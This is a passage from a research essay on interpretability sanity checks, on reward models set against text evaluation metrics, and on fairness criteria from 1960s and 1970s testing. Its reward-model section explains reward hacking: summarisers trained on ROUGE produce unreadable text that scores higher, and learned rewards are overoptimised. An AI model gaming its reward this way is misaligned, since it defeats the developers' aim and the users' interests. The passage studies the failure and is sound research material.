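Sharkey's co-authors on the 2025 survey "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" include Nanda as well as Geiger and Casper, a combination that would have been surprising a few years earlier. The survey cites Saphra and Wiegreffe on the meaning of "mechanistic" and lists probes, with their known weaknesses, among the field's methods.

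In 2026 Shi and colleagues searched a preprint repository, the computational linguists' archive and an online collection of interpretability reports, which together cover the places where both groups publish. Their introduction immediately connects superposition to Olshausen and Field, but the older and newer vocabularies have been slower to merge. Their search terms included "superposition", "polysemanticity" and "dictionary learning", but not "entanglement", "distributed coding" or "sparse coding". They also followed references backwards from the papers they found, which is still the surest way to find earlier work that uses the older terms.

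## Interpretation methods that also find structure in untrained networks

Probes and sparse autoencoders nearly always find some structure in a network. To check whether that structure came from training, researchers can use a *random-weights control*, which means running the same method on an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights. If the method finds the same structure in both networks, the result does not show that the trained network learned it.

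Structure found in an untrained network may be a fluke, which turns up whenever somebody looks in enough places, or it may be real but come from the input. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can recognise the word "table" from its activations and label it a noun, even though the network has learned nothing about grammar.

### A dead salmon and random sentence encoders

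In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis of the time found points in the brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts, the mistake was to test many points without correcting for their number. If 10,000 points contain only noise and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the test, about ten will pass by chance, and a stricter threshold removes them.

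Interpretation methods can find structure that comes from the input rather than from training. Computational linguists ran into this problem in 2018, when Alexis Conneau and colleagues used probes to test what sentence representations contain. As a baseline, they included untrained LSTMs, which are networks that read a sentence word by word. The untrained networks beat many trained ones on several tests, including identifying which words a sentence contains.

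Later that year Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, also trained probes on untrained LSTMs. They found that the size of the probe's training set helps to distinguish trained networks from untrained ones, because a probe on random activations has to memorise words one at a time, which takes more examples than learning a general rule. Zhang and Bowman traced their method to *reservoir computing*, an older technique that leaves a random network fixed and trains only a simple readout. This technique works only if the random network preserves information about its input, so researchers in another field already knew the main reason why probes succeed on untrained networks.

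Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, built three untrained sentence encoders, one of them a reservoir computing network. All three combined pretrained word vectors, and they classified sentences well enough that Wieting and Kiela proposed them as baselines for future work. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) describes untrained models as a widely used baseline. In its tests, they did better than always guessing the most frequent answer but far worse than trained models.

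### Saliency maps and edge detectors

A month after Zhang and Bowman's paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same control for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence an image classifier's output. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the map at each step with the original.

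The plain gradient passed because its maps changed as the weights were randomized. *Guided backpropagation* also computes a gradient, but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. It failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a model.

Other methods gave mixed results. One popular type of map multiplies each pixel by its gradient. For a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the map is (w₁x₁, w₂x₂), so a black pixel, whose value is zero, stays zero whatever the weights are. The shape of a white digit on a black background therefore stays visible after any change to the network. The maps from randomised networks looked convincing, but their positive and negative values no longer matched those from the trained network. The signed rank correlation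 between the two fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as relevant. They argue, by analogy with medical scans, that if an explanation stays the same after the diagnoses are assigned at random, it cannot have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

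However, the test's result depends on the pictures used. If a picture contains a single object, a map that outlines the object looks right for almost any network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects and trained one network to recognise the first and another to recognise the second. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures. It highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps differed visibly from those for a random network. A failure on ordinary photographs therefore doesn't prove that a method's maps never depend on the model. The original test was still in use years later, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applied it to a new image classifier's maps.

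### Random labels for probes

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) kept the trained network and randomised the task instead. Their *control task* assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stays the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be an adverb. A probe can learn these assignments only by memorising words. They define *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

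Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on labelling parts of speech and 71.2% on a control task with random labels, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of probe did slightly better with random answers than with real ones. Probes on ELMo's first layer labelled parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second layer, but those on the second were more selective, at 31.4.

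Hewitt and Liang offered control tasks as a complement to untrained networks and cited Zhang and Bowman. The main objections concerned the design of the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but points out that the control task gives each word the same label everywhere, so a lookup table can solve it, whereas an English word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. A representation that makes words easy to tell apart also helps, in which case low selectivity is partly due to the network.

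### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the random-weights control on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers also released the untrained starting weights. For each size, they trained autoencoders on the activations of the trained model and of four altered versions.

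One version had the original starting weights. In two others, Heap and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, which kept the weights about as large as before. One of these kept the learned word embeddings, and the other randomised them too. The fourth version, a noise control, kept the trained weights but received a new random vector for each occurrence of a word, so even repeats of the same word looked unrelated.

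An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to check by hand, so researchers commonly have a language model check them. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and used Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters. The model read passages that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. It then received passages with certain words marked and judged from the description whether those words had activated the feature. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect judgement.

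| Version of the model | Explanation scores, largest model | Spread of features over words |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | well above chance | increases in later layers |
| Original starting weights | close to trained | low |
| Random weights, learned embeddings | close to trained | low |
| Random weights, random embeddings | close to trained | low |
| Trained weights, noise as input | near chance | high in every layer |

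For the largest model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. In many settings, the autoencoders also reconstructed activations about equally well for both versions. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

The features themselves were different. One feature from an untrained model responded to "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. It had found a word, with no regard to meaning, and a word is easy to describe. To measure this, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated a feature most and calculated the share pₜ of its total activation that fell on each word or word fragment t. The *entropy* of these shares is

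H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Measured in bits, a feature that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. Entropy stayed low in randomised models but rose from layer to layer in trained ones, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. Some features of the trained model responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions. Researchers hope to find features like these, but an average score does not show whether they are present.

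Part of the explanation may lie in the algebra of superposition. Suppose that an input is x = Dz, where z contains a few active features and the columns of D are their directions. A layer of random weights W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z

Only the directions of the features have changed. If three features are stored in a plane, the points still lie on three rays, so an autoencoder can find them. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In experiments with artificial data, small random networks seemed to preserve this structure and sometimes sharpen it, but Heap and colleagues did not establish which effect matters in language models.

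Heap and colleagues first titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* in January 2025. The 2026 ICLR version has a title about metrics, which fits the evidence better. They do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from a trained model. They tested one family of models and used one model to write the explanations.

### Forgotten, or checked only at small scale?

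Safety researchers had run this control before. When Anthropic reported its first sparse autoencoders on a language model in 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared their one-layer model with a random one, and the explanation scores differed clearly between the two. In 2024 Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues discuss both results, and their own finding for small models agrees with the first. Researchers had not forgotten the control, but the method's success on a small model poorly predicted the results on larger ones.

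The work on sentence probes is a better candidate for neglect. Heap and colleagues cite Adebayo's paper for the control, but they cite none of the studies that applied probes to untrained language networks. Those studies had shown by 2018 that untrained networks are good at preserving which words they have read, which is close to what Heap and colleagues found with the entropy measure. Anyone who knew the studies would have suspected that an untrained model's features stood for single words, and could have checked before relying on explanation scores. The delay after Anthropic's paper was little more than a year, but dictionaries grew to tens of millions of directions in that time.

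Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, then randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. Their title echoes Adebayo's, but they cite Heap's paper and not Adebayo's. In the best-performing version, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The features scored 0.87 for explanations, compared with 0.90 for features from ordinary training. On a test of whether features can be used to edit one fact without changing others, the scores were 0.73 for this version and 0.72 for ordinary training.

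These figures are less damaging than they look. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature, since √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. A random direction in the model Korznikov and colleagues used, which has 2,304 dimensions, would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When they fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.55. Accuracy at detecting a concept from a single feature hardly changed, at 0.69 against 0.72, so that test does look weak.

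### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which first appeared in December 2025, argues that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a test against a suitable alternative. The basic test compares a trained network with B randomised copies:

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

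If none of 100 copies does as well as the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applies this test to BERT. Probes on every layer distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies. This is plausible because the probes read an average over the whole text, and words such as "awful" reveal the sentiment. For parts of speech, only the middle layers outperformed the random copies.

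A third experiment tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model, a task other researchers had used to look for an internal map of the world. The learned word embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. With random layers on top, this fell to 38% by the last layer, and trained layers did somewhat better than random ones. So much of the map was already in the embeddings. Randomising the embeddings too would have tested something different, so researchers need to specify what they randomised.

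The paper acknowledges that beating random networks is an easy test to pass, and raises the larger concern that several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. For example, if a network reaches the same answer by two separate routes, a circuit containing either route alone reproduces the behaviour. Comparison with a random-weights network doesn't help researchers choose between the two circuits, since training produced both routes. The paper proposes defining in advance which questions an explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed and how to measure errors. If more than one explanation does best, researchers should report all of them or find experiments that separate them.

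The paper also answers the objection that better methods will solve the problem without a statistical framework. It replies that many of the improvements so far, such as limits on a probe's complexity and random baselines, were statistical remedies introduced one case at a time. Another objection is that explanations should be judged by whether they are useful, but a test of usefulness without a baseline can also produce false positives. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. This is sensible but leaves a large loophole, because much of interpretability research is exploratory.

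### Whether papers now run the control

Practice in late 2026 is uneven. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and recommends both random language models and random autoencoder components as controls. Yet its table of what counts as strong evidence for a feature's meaning includes difficult counterexamples and does not mention untrained networks. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) evaluates hundreds of autoencoders against five criteria, none of which requires a feature to be a product of training. The criteria include whether each feature has one meaning and whether features duplicate each other.

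*Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a language model designed to have understandable neurons. It compares the model's explanation scores with those of ordinary trained models and with the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Heap's results suggest that random guessing is too weak a baseline, since an untrained network can easily score above it.

Control tasks are better established. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents them as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to probes that predict whether activations from one point in a model's reasoning will lead it to the right answer when transplanted into another run. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the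 labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in their main results did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

Computing time may account for some of the difference. Retraining a probe on random labels takes little compute, but a random-weights control for a sparse autoencoder requires training a new autoencoder. Korznikov's group needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train each one. At that rate, comparing a trained model with 20 random-weight copies, the fewest that can give a p-value below 0.05, would take about ten days.

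## Reward models and the older study of text evaluation metrics

A *reward model* scores a language model's outputs so that developers can train the language model to score higher. An *evaluation metric* scores outputs to measure how good a system is. Both take a text and return a number that should agree with human judgement, and researchers build them in much the same way. People working on translation and summarisation have designed and tested metrics since the early 2000s. Reward models for text became popular only after 2020, largely through AI safety research, and developers now use them to make chatbots helpful and harmless. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that the two fields mostly ignore each other and keep running into the same problems.

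### When a score becomes a target

ROUGE, a standard metric for summaries, compares a summary with a *reference*, which is a summary of the same text by a person. The simplest version counts shared words:

ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in summary + words in reference)

A repeated word counts only as often as it appears in the reference.

Suppose the reference is "The storm closed the airport and the port for two days", which has 11 words. "Flights and ships stopped for two days after heavy winds" is a decent summary, but only four of its ten words match the reference, and it scores 0.38. The string "the the the storm storm airport airport closed and for" also has ten words, but eight of them match, and it scores 0.76.

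A summariser writes without access to the reference, so it has to guess which words the reference contains. A third "the" raises the overlap score fairly often, because many human summaries contain three, while "winds" raises it only if the person happened to use that word. If overlap is the only reward, training therefore pushes the summariser towards likely words, repeated as often as people tend to use them, whether or not they form a sentence.

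ROUGE can still be a reasonable measure for comparing systems that all try to write normal sentences, since the one that includes more of the right words is often better. But training pushes a model towards whatever raises the score, including text that no sensible writer would produce and that nobody considered when testing the metric. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. The corresponding term in machine learning is *reward hacking*, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of learning the intended behaviour. Dario Amodei and colleagues described the problem in a 2016 paper on AI safety.

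### Training on BLEU and ROUGE

Text generators usually learn by predicting the next word of a human text. During training they always continue from correct words, but afterwards they continue from their own, and their errors accumulate. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and three colleagues named this mismatch *exposure bias* in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). To address it, they used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model generates whole texts and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. They used ROUGE and BLEU, a similar metric for translation, as rewards, and noted that any other metric would work just as easily.

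Google soon tried this on a large translation system, with a reward called GLEU, a variant of BLEU that works better on single sentences. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that this training raised the English-to-French BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16, but that human raters saw almost no improvement. The paper gives three possible reasons: the raters compared only 500 examples, the BLEU gain was small, and BLEU may not match what people value in a translation.

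The problem was plainer in summarisation. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, had their system write two summaries of each news article. It wrote ŷ by always picking the most probable next word, and yˢ by picking words at random according to their probabilities. Training then minimised

(r(ŷ) − r(yˢ)) × log p(yˢ)

where r is the ROUGE score and p(yˢ) is the probability that the system gives to the random summary. If the random summary scores higher, the bracket is negative, and training makes that summary more probable.

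The table compares this with ordinary training and with a mixture of the two. People rated readability from 1 to 10, and these ratings also appear in *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022).

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 38.30 | 6.76 |
| ROUGE only | 41.16 | 4.18 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 |

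The system with the best ROUGE score, 41.16, was by far the hardest to read. The paper's abstract does not make this clear, because it reports that score and then says that people found "our model" better, when they actually preferred a different system, the mixed model.

Paulus and colleagues had expected trouble. They warned that a system can game a metric like ROUGE, and proposed the mixture as the remedy:

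L = γ × L(reward) + (1 − γ) × L(next word)

Training on next-word prediction keeps the text fluent, while the reward moves it closer to the reference. Google had combined the two in a similar way for translation. Paulus and colleagues also stopped their system from repeating any three-word sequence, although summarisers never trained on ROUGE repeated themselves too.

Other researchers changed the reward. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018), Ramakanth Pasunuru and Mohit Bansal added one reward for covering the important content and another for statements that follow logically from the source. People found the resulting summaries more relevant and readable than an earlier system's. Around the same time, researchers began to use metrics that compare meanings instead of words. Gehrmann credits these metrics with reducing reward hacking considerably.

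By 2020, researchers had an orderly way to test a learned metric before using it as a reward. They trained BLEURT on human ratings, tested it in an annual competition that compares metrics with human judgement, and only then tried it as a reward. *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) shows another good practice from this field by training translation systems on some metrics and checking the results with BLEURT, which was not used in training.

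### From Atari games to InstructGPT

Safety researchers came to reward models from a different direction. They wanted to train systems towards goals that nobody could write down as a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a program playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot. People chose the clip they preferred, and a neural network learned to give each clip a reward r so that

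P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

With rewards of 2 and 1, for example, people should prefer the first clip 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues credit the formula to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. They found that they had to keep collecting comparisons during training, or the program would exploit weaknesses in the learned reward. Their review of earlier work covers learning from human preferences but not text metrics, which is reasonable in a paper about games and robots.

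Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, where the older work was directly relevant. They collected about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries, trained a reward model on them, and trained a summariser to maximise

R = r − β × log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability that the summariser now gives to a summary, and p_old is the probability it gave before this stage of training. The second term, the *KL penalty*, keeps the summariser close to where it started. If β is 0.1, a summary that has become 100 times more probable loses 0.46 points. The penalty serves much the same purpose as Paulus's mixture, since both keep the system close to ordinary human writing. Stiennon and colleagues took the penalty from earlier work on dialogue.

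They knew the earlier work on metrics, mentioning a "rich literature" on training with ROUGE and BLEU and citing both Ranzato and Paulus. They also cite Florian Böhm and colleagues. In 2019, Böhm's group had learned a reward from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and produced summaries that people preferred to those of a system trained on ROUGE.

Peer review strengthened the connection between reward models and older evaluation metrics. In the public NeurIPS reviews of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), one reviewer objected that nobody had shown ROUGE to be a worse target, and that human feedback would be pointless if training on ROUGE worked equally well. The final paper compares the two by having a model write many summaries and keeping the one with the highest score. As the number of summaries grew, the quality of those chosen with ROUGE peaked earlier and at a much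 lower level than the quality of those chosen with the reward models.

The learned reward had the same weakness. Light training against it improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, until people tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower. Stiennon and colleagues note that this also happens with ROUGE, citing Paulus. Their results show why a metric's record on older systems is a poor guide. ROUGE matched people's preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from ordinary systems, but in only about 50% of comparisons between summaries from the system trained on human feedback, which is no better than chance. The reward model matched people's preferences in 62% of the latter comparisons.

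*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to almost anything a user might ask. The resulting model, InstructGPT, was a forerunner of ChatGPT. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Ouyang and colleagues cite Böhm and two papers on translation, and they report that their reward models predicted the choices of the people whose judgements they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and other people's choices 69.6% of the time. Gehrmann is therefore wrong to write that their paper has no references to earlier reinforcement learning for text generation and does not evaluate its reward model. But their review of earlier work omits the long list of work on ROUGE and BLEU that Stiennon's paper gives. They also cite one of the translation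 papers, by Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues, as an example of human feedback, although Bahdanau and colleagues trained their model on BLEU.

Ouyang and colleagues also added a term that rewards the model for predicting ordinary text, because training on human feedback alone had made it worse at some standard tests. The combined objective has nearly the same form as Paulus's 2017 mixture, with general text in place of reference summaries. The review of earlier work in Ouyang's paper doesn't mention Paulus.

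The later work added a great deal to the earlier research. ROUGE and BLEU score text against a reference, but a request for a story or a list of ideas has no single correct answer. Learning a reward from comparisons made it possible to train on such requests. The InstructGPT paper reports that open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of what the model's users asked for.

### Counting citations between the fields

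In an October 2025 paper, Gehrmann tries to measure how separate the two fields are. Gehrmann works at Bloomberg and has spent years on evaluation metrics, so this is another complaint from the field whose work went uncited.

He used the Semantic Scholar database to collect up to 300 papers a year on each subject from 2021 to 2025, with roughly 10,000 citations per subject per year. He also looked at *LLM-as-a-judge*, which means asking a general language model to grade texts, but found only 76 papers on it over three years. He assigned each cited paper to a field by searching its title and abstract for keywords: "metric" or "metrics" for evaluation metrics, "judge" for LLM-as-a-judge, and "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy" for reward models.

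Citations between the two fields made up less than 10% of the total. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to their own field, compared with 15–20% in metrics papers. Reward-model papers drew mostly on machine learning conferences, while metrics papers spread their citations more evenly across several fields. In 2025, the work cited was 3.6 years old on average in reward-model papers and 5.0 years old in metrics papers. About 62% of the citations in reward-model papers went to work less than two years old, compared with 47% in metrics papers.

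The keywords make these percentages unreliable, as Gehrmann warns. Paulus's abstract mentions reinforcement learning but not metrics, so when a reward-model paper cites this classic warning about ROUGE, the method counts it as a citation within the reward-model field. Stiennon's abstract uses the word "metrics" twice, so a citation of that paper can be miscounted as a citation of the metrics literature. "Policy" is a standard term throughout reinforcement learning and probably inflates the 40%. The percentages changed little when Gehrmann used only the top 100 or 200 papers, but that doesn't make them reliable if the keywords consistently misclassify papers.

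It is also unclear what percentage to expect. Metrics papers cite their own field only 15–20% of the time, so a rate just under 10% for another field would not be tiny. The figures for venues and ages don't depend on the keywords for cited papers, so they are better evidence that reward-model researchers read mostly recent work from machine learning conferences.

A more concrete sign of separation is that both fields have had to deal with the same flaws. In 2019 Simeng Sun and colleagues warned that differences in length distort comparisons between summarisers. Stiennon's reward model was also biased towards long summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues had checked for this bias and corrected their main results for length, but in 2023 another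 group still found that language models used as judges preferred wordy answers.

### Two tests of what the gap costs

To find out whether either field would gain from reading the other, Gehrmann ran two small experiments.

The first used a benchmark for reward models in many languages, published in 2025. In one part, a model sees two translations and must choose the one people rated higher. Its creators found that models struggled with the hard cases and wrote that these required more sophisticated mechanisms, but they tested no translation metrics. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 2022 metric that has 550 million parameters and needs no reference translation. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on the hard cases for CometKiwi and the two best models from the benchmark, GPT-4o and the open model Aya Expanse.

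| Direction | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 86 | 80 | 79 |
| Chinese to English | 59 | 77 | 76 |
| English to German | 68 | 61 | 69 |
| German to English | 59 | 71 | 62 |
| Average | 68.0 | 72.3 | 71.5 |

Gehrmann emphasises the translations out of English, where the old metric did as well as the large models or better. Into English it did worse, and at 59% it was not far above guessing. Its average is about four points below the large models'. All the scores are whole numbers, which suggests around 100 pairs per direction, so the six-point lead over GPT-4o in Chinese could easily be luck, though the 18-point deficit in the other direction probably isn't. The experiment shows that a cheap, three-year-old metric was a serious competitor that the benchmark should have included, but not that the problem of judging hard translations was already solved.

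The second experiment used SEAHORSE, a collection of more than 100,000 human judgements of summaries that Gehrmann helped to create. The task was to decide whether the article supports everything in a summary. Gehrmann gave general language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same instructions the human raters had received, and tested them on 7,793 summaries. The correlation between their answers and the human judgements was at most 0.50, compared with 0.59 for a dedicated metric from 2023.

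The metric had an advantage because its developers had trained it on other judgements from the same collection. It could learn these raters' habits, including any recurring mistakes, while the general models were given only the instructions. The two reasoning models agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with one another only 73%. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that both models rely on similar features of the text, but it could also mean that they apply the instructions more consistently than people do. He mentions a similar study in which general models beat dedicated metrics, and concludes that the question is open. Language models have also improved a great deal since 2025.

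So the measured harm from the gap is small. Someone building a reward for translation or factual accuracy may overlook an existing metric that works and takes little compute, and a benchmark without such metrics can make a problem look less explored than it is. Neither experiment involved training a model on any of these scores, so the results don't show whether a better metric would have produced a better chatbot.

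There is good reason to doubt that it would do so automatically. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward model's score on existing benchmarks poorly predicts the quality of the models trained with it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues) found that two reward models with similar accuracy, the usual test measure, can differ in how badly training exploits them. Accuracy depends only on which of two texts gets the higher score, but training also depends on the size of the difference. Gehrmann recommends checking whether the size of the difference is meaningful, as researchers who study metrics already do, and testing new methods on the benchmarks of both fields.

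He does not want the fields to merge. If everyone trained on the same scores they used for evaluation, Goodhart's law would make the evaluation unreliable too.

### Work that joins the fields in 2026

Some newer work routinely uses both literatures. One reason is the spread of *rubrics*, lists of specific criteria that a reward model checks one by one, much as older metrics measured separate qualities such as fluency and accuracy. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites both work on rewards and tools built for evaluation. In *RLAR* (2026), an AI agent chooses a reward for each task. Its instructions call for expertise in "reward models and evaluation metrics" and list BLEU and ROUGE as options, which reintroduces rewards that researchers knew how to game by 2017.

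Translation researchers still have to guard against the old failures. *PEGRL* (2026) gives a reward of −1 to any output that repeats itself excessively or doesn't stop. *Mending the Holes* (2026) deals with reward hacking in multilingual translation systems and reports its results with MetricX, a learned metric from the translation field.

The two fields' vocabularies are still diverging, however, and a search for "meta-evaluation" will now find two meanings. Metrics researchers have used the term since at least 2007 for testing a metric against human judgement. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) uses it for asking a language model questions such as "Is the answer correct?" and taking the probability of a "yes" as the reward.

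## Fairness criteria: from educational testing in the 1960s to risk scores in 2016

Employers, colleges and courts use scores to make decisions about people, and a score may treat one group worse than another. In 2016 a dispute about a risk score used in American courts led several groups of researchers to define fairness mathematically and prove that some of the definitions conflict. Researchers studying educational and employment tests had published most of the same definitions by 1976 and had also noticed the conflict.

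Fairness usually counts as a topic in AI ethics rather than AI safety, but it is included here because the rediscovery is unusually well documented. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) matches fairness criteria from machine learning with earlier ones from educational testing, criterion by criterion. Hutchinson and Mitchell were both machine learning researchers at Google, so the neglected work was not their own.

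### Test bias after the Civil Rights Act

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed racial discrimination by universities that receive federal money and by many employers. Many of these universities and employers used standardised tests to choose applicants, and critics soon asked whether the tests were biased. A gap between the average scores of Black and white applicants did not prove bias, because unequal schooling could also cause one.

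*Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966) defined a test as biased for a group if its predictions for the group's members are consistently higher or lower than their actual results. Suppose one formula predicts every student's college grades from the SAT, an admissions test. If it predicts an average grade of 2.5 for a certain score, and Black students with that score go on to average 2.8, the test is biased against them.

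Cleary worked for the Educational Testing Service, which produced the SAT, and checked the test's predictions at three racially integrated colleges. The two eastern colleges showed no significant difference between Black and white students. At the third, in the southwest, the predictions for Black students were too high, so by this definition the test was slightly biased in their favour. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that larger studies later found the same kind of overprediction.

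In the same year, Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination in hiring as a situation where two people are equally likely to succeed in a job but not equally likely to get it. It is hard to check whether a case meets this definition, because an employer can see whether somebody succeeded but not how likely success was beforehand.

### Fairness to applicants who would succeed

A college can satisfy Cleary's definition and still admit hardly anyone from a group with lower average scores, even if many of its members would have done well. Researchers in the 1970s therefore looked at the decisions that colleges and employers make with a test, which have four possible outcomes:

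| | Would succeed | Would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Rejected | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed selecting people from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed, which makes (TP + FP) / (TP + FN) the same for every group. If 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, the selection rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80.

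In *Bias in Selection*, a 1972 report for the American College Testing Program, Cole instead equalised TP / (TP + FN), the chance that a person who would succeed is selected, and named the rule the "equal opportunity model". In 1973 Robert Linn described, but did not recommend, a rule that equalises TP / (TP + FP), the share of selected people who succeed.

These rules can give very different results even if the test predicts equally well for everyone. In one of Cole's examples, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. The minority applicants score lower on average, and 31% of them would succeed, compared with 50% of the majority applicants.

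| Rule | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted performance (Cleary) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| In proportion to success (Thorndike) | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Equal chance for those who would succeed (Cole) | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Equal selection rates | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Cole's main argument concerned tests that predict performance poorly for one group. The predicted results for that group's members all lie close to the group's average, so few of them reach a high cut-off. Selecting by predicted performance therefore penalises them for the college's failure to find a better test. Under the equal opportunity model, the college must admit more people from that group until it finds one. In Cole's five examples, this lowered the share of selected people who would succeed by no more than seven percentage points, from 88% to 81%.

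In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro proposed the same criterion for machine learning and called it "equality of opportunity". They too argued that it moves the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker.

### The old criteria and their new names

In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fairness. The lead article, by Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick, considered several criteria, including a pair that requires that people who would succeed have the same chance of selection in every group, and that people who would fail have the same chance of rejection. Machine learning researchers now call this *equalized odds* or *separation*. It means that once the outcome is known, a person's group gives no further information about the decision.

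The other pair, now called *sufficiency*, requires that selected people succeed equally often in every group, and that rejected people would have failed equally often in every group. When both hold, a person's group gives no further information about the outcome once the decision is known.

The table follows Hutchinson and Mitchell's comparison.

| Testing criterion | Machine learning counterpart | How close the match is |
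|---|---|---|
| Guion (1966) | individual fairness | special case |
| Cleary (1966) | sufficiency | same if scores and outcomes are normally distributed |
| Thorndike (1971) | none | |
| Darlington (1971): no correlation between group and score | demographic parity | same if the variables are normally distributed |
| Cole (1973) | equality of opportunity | identical |
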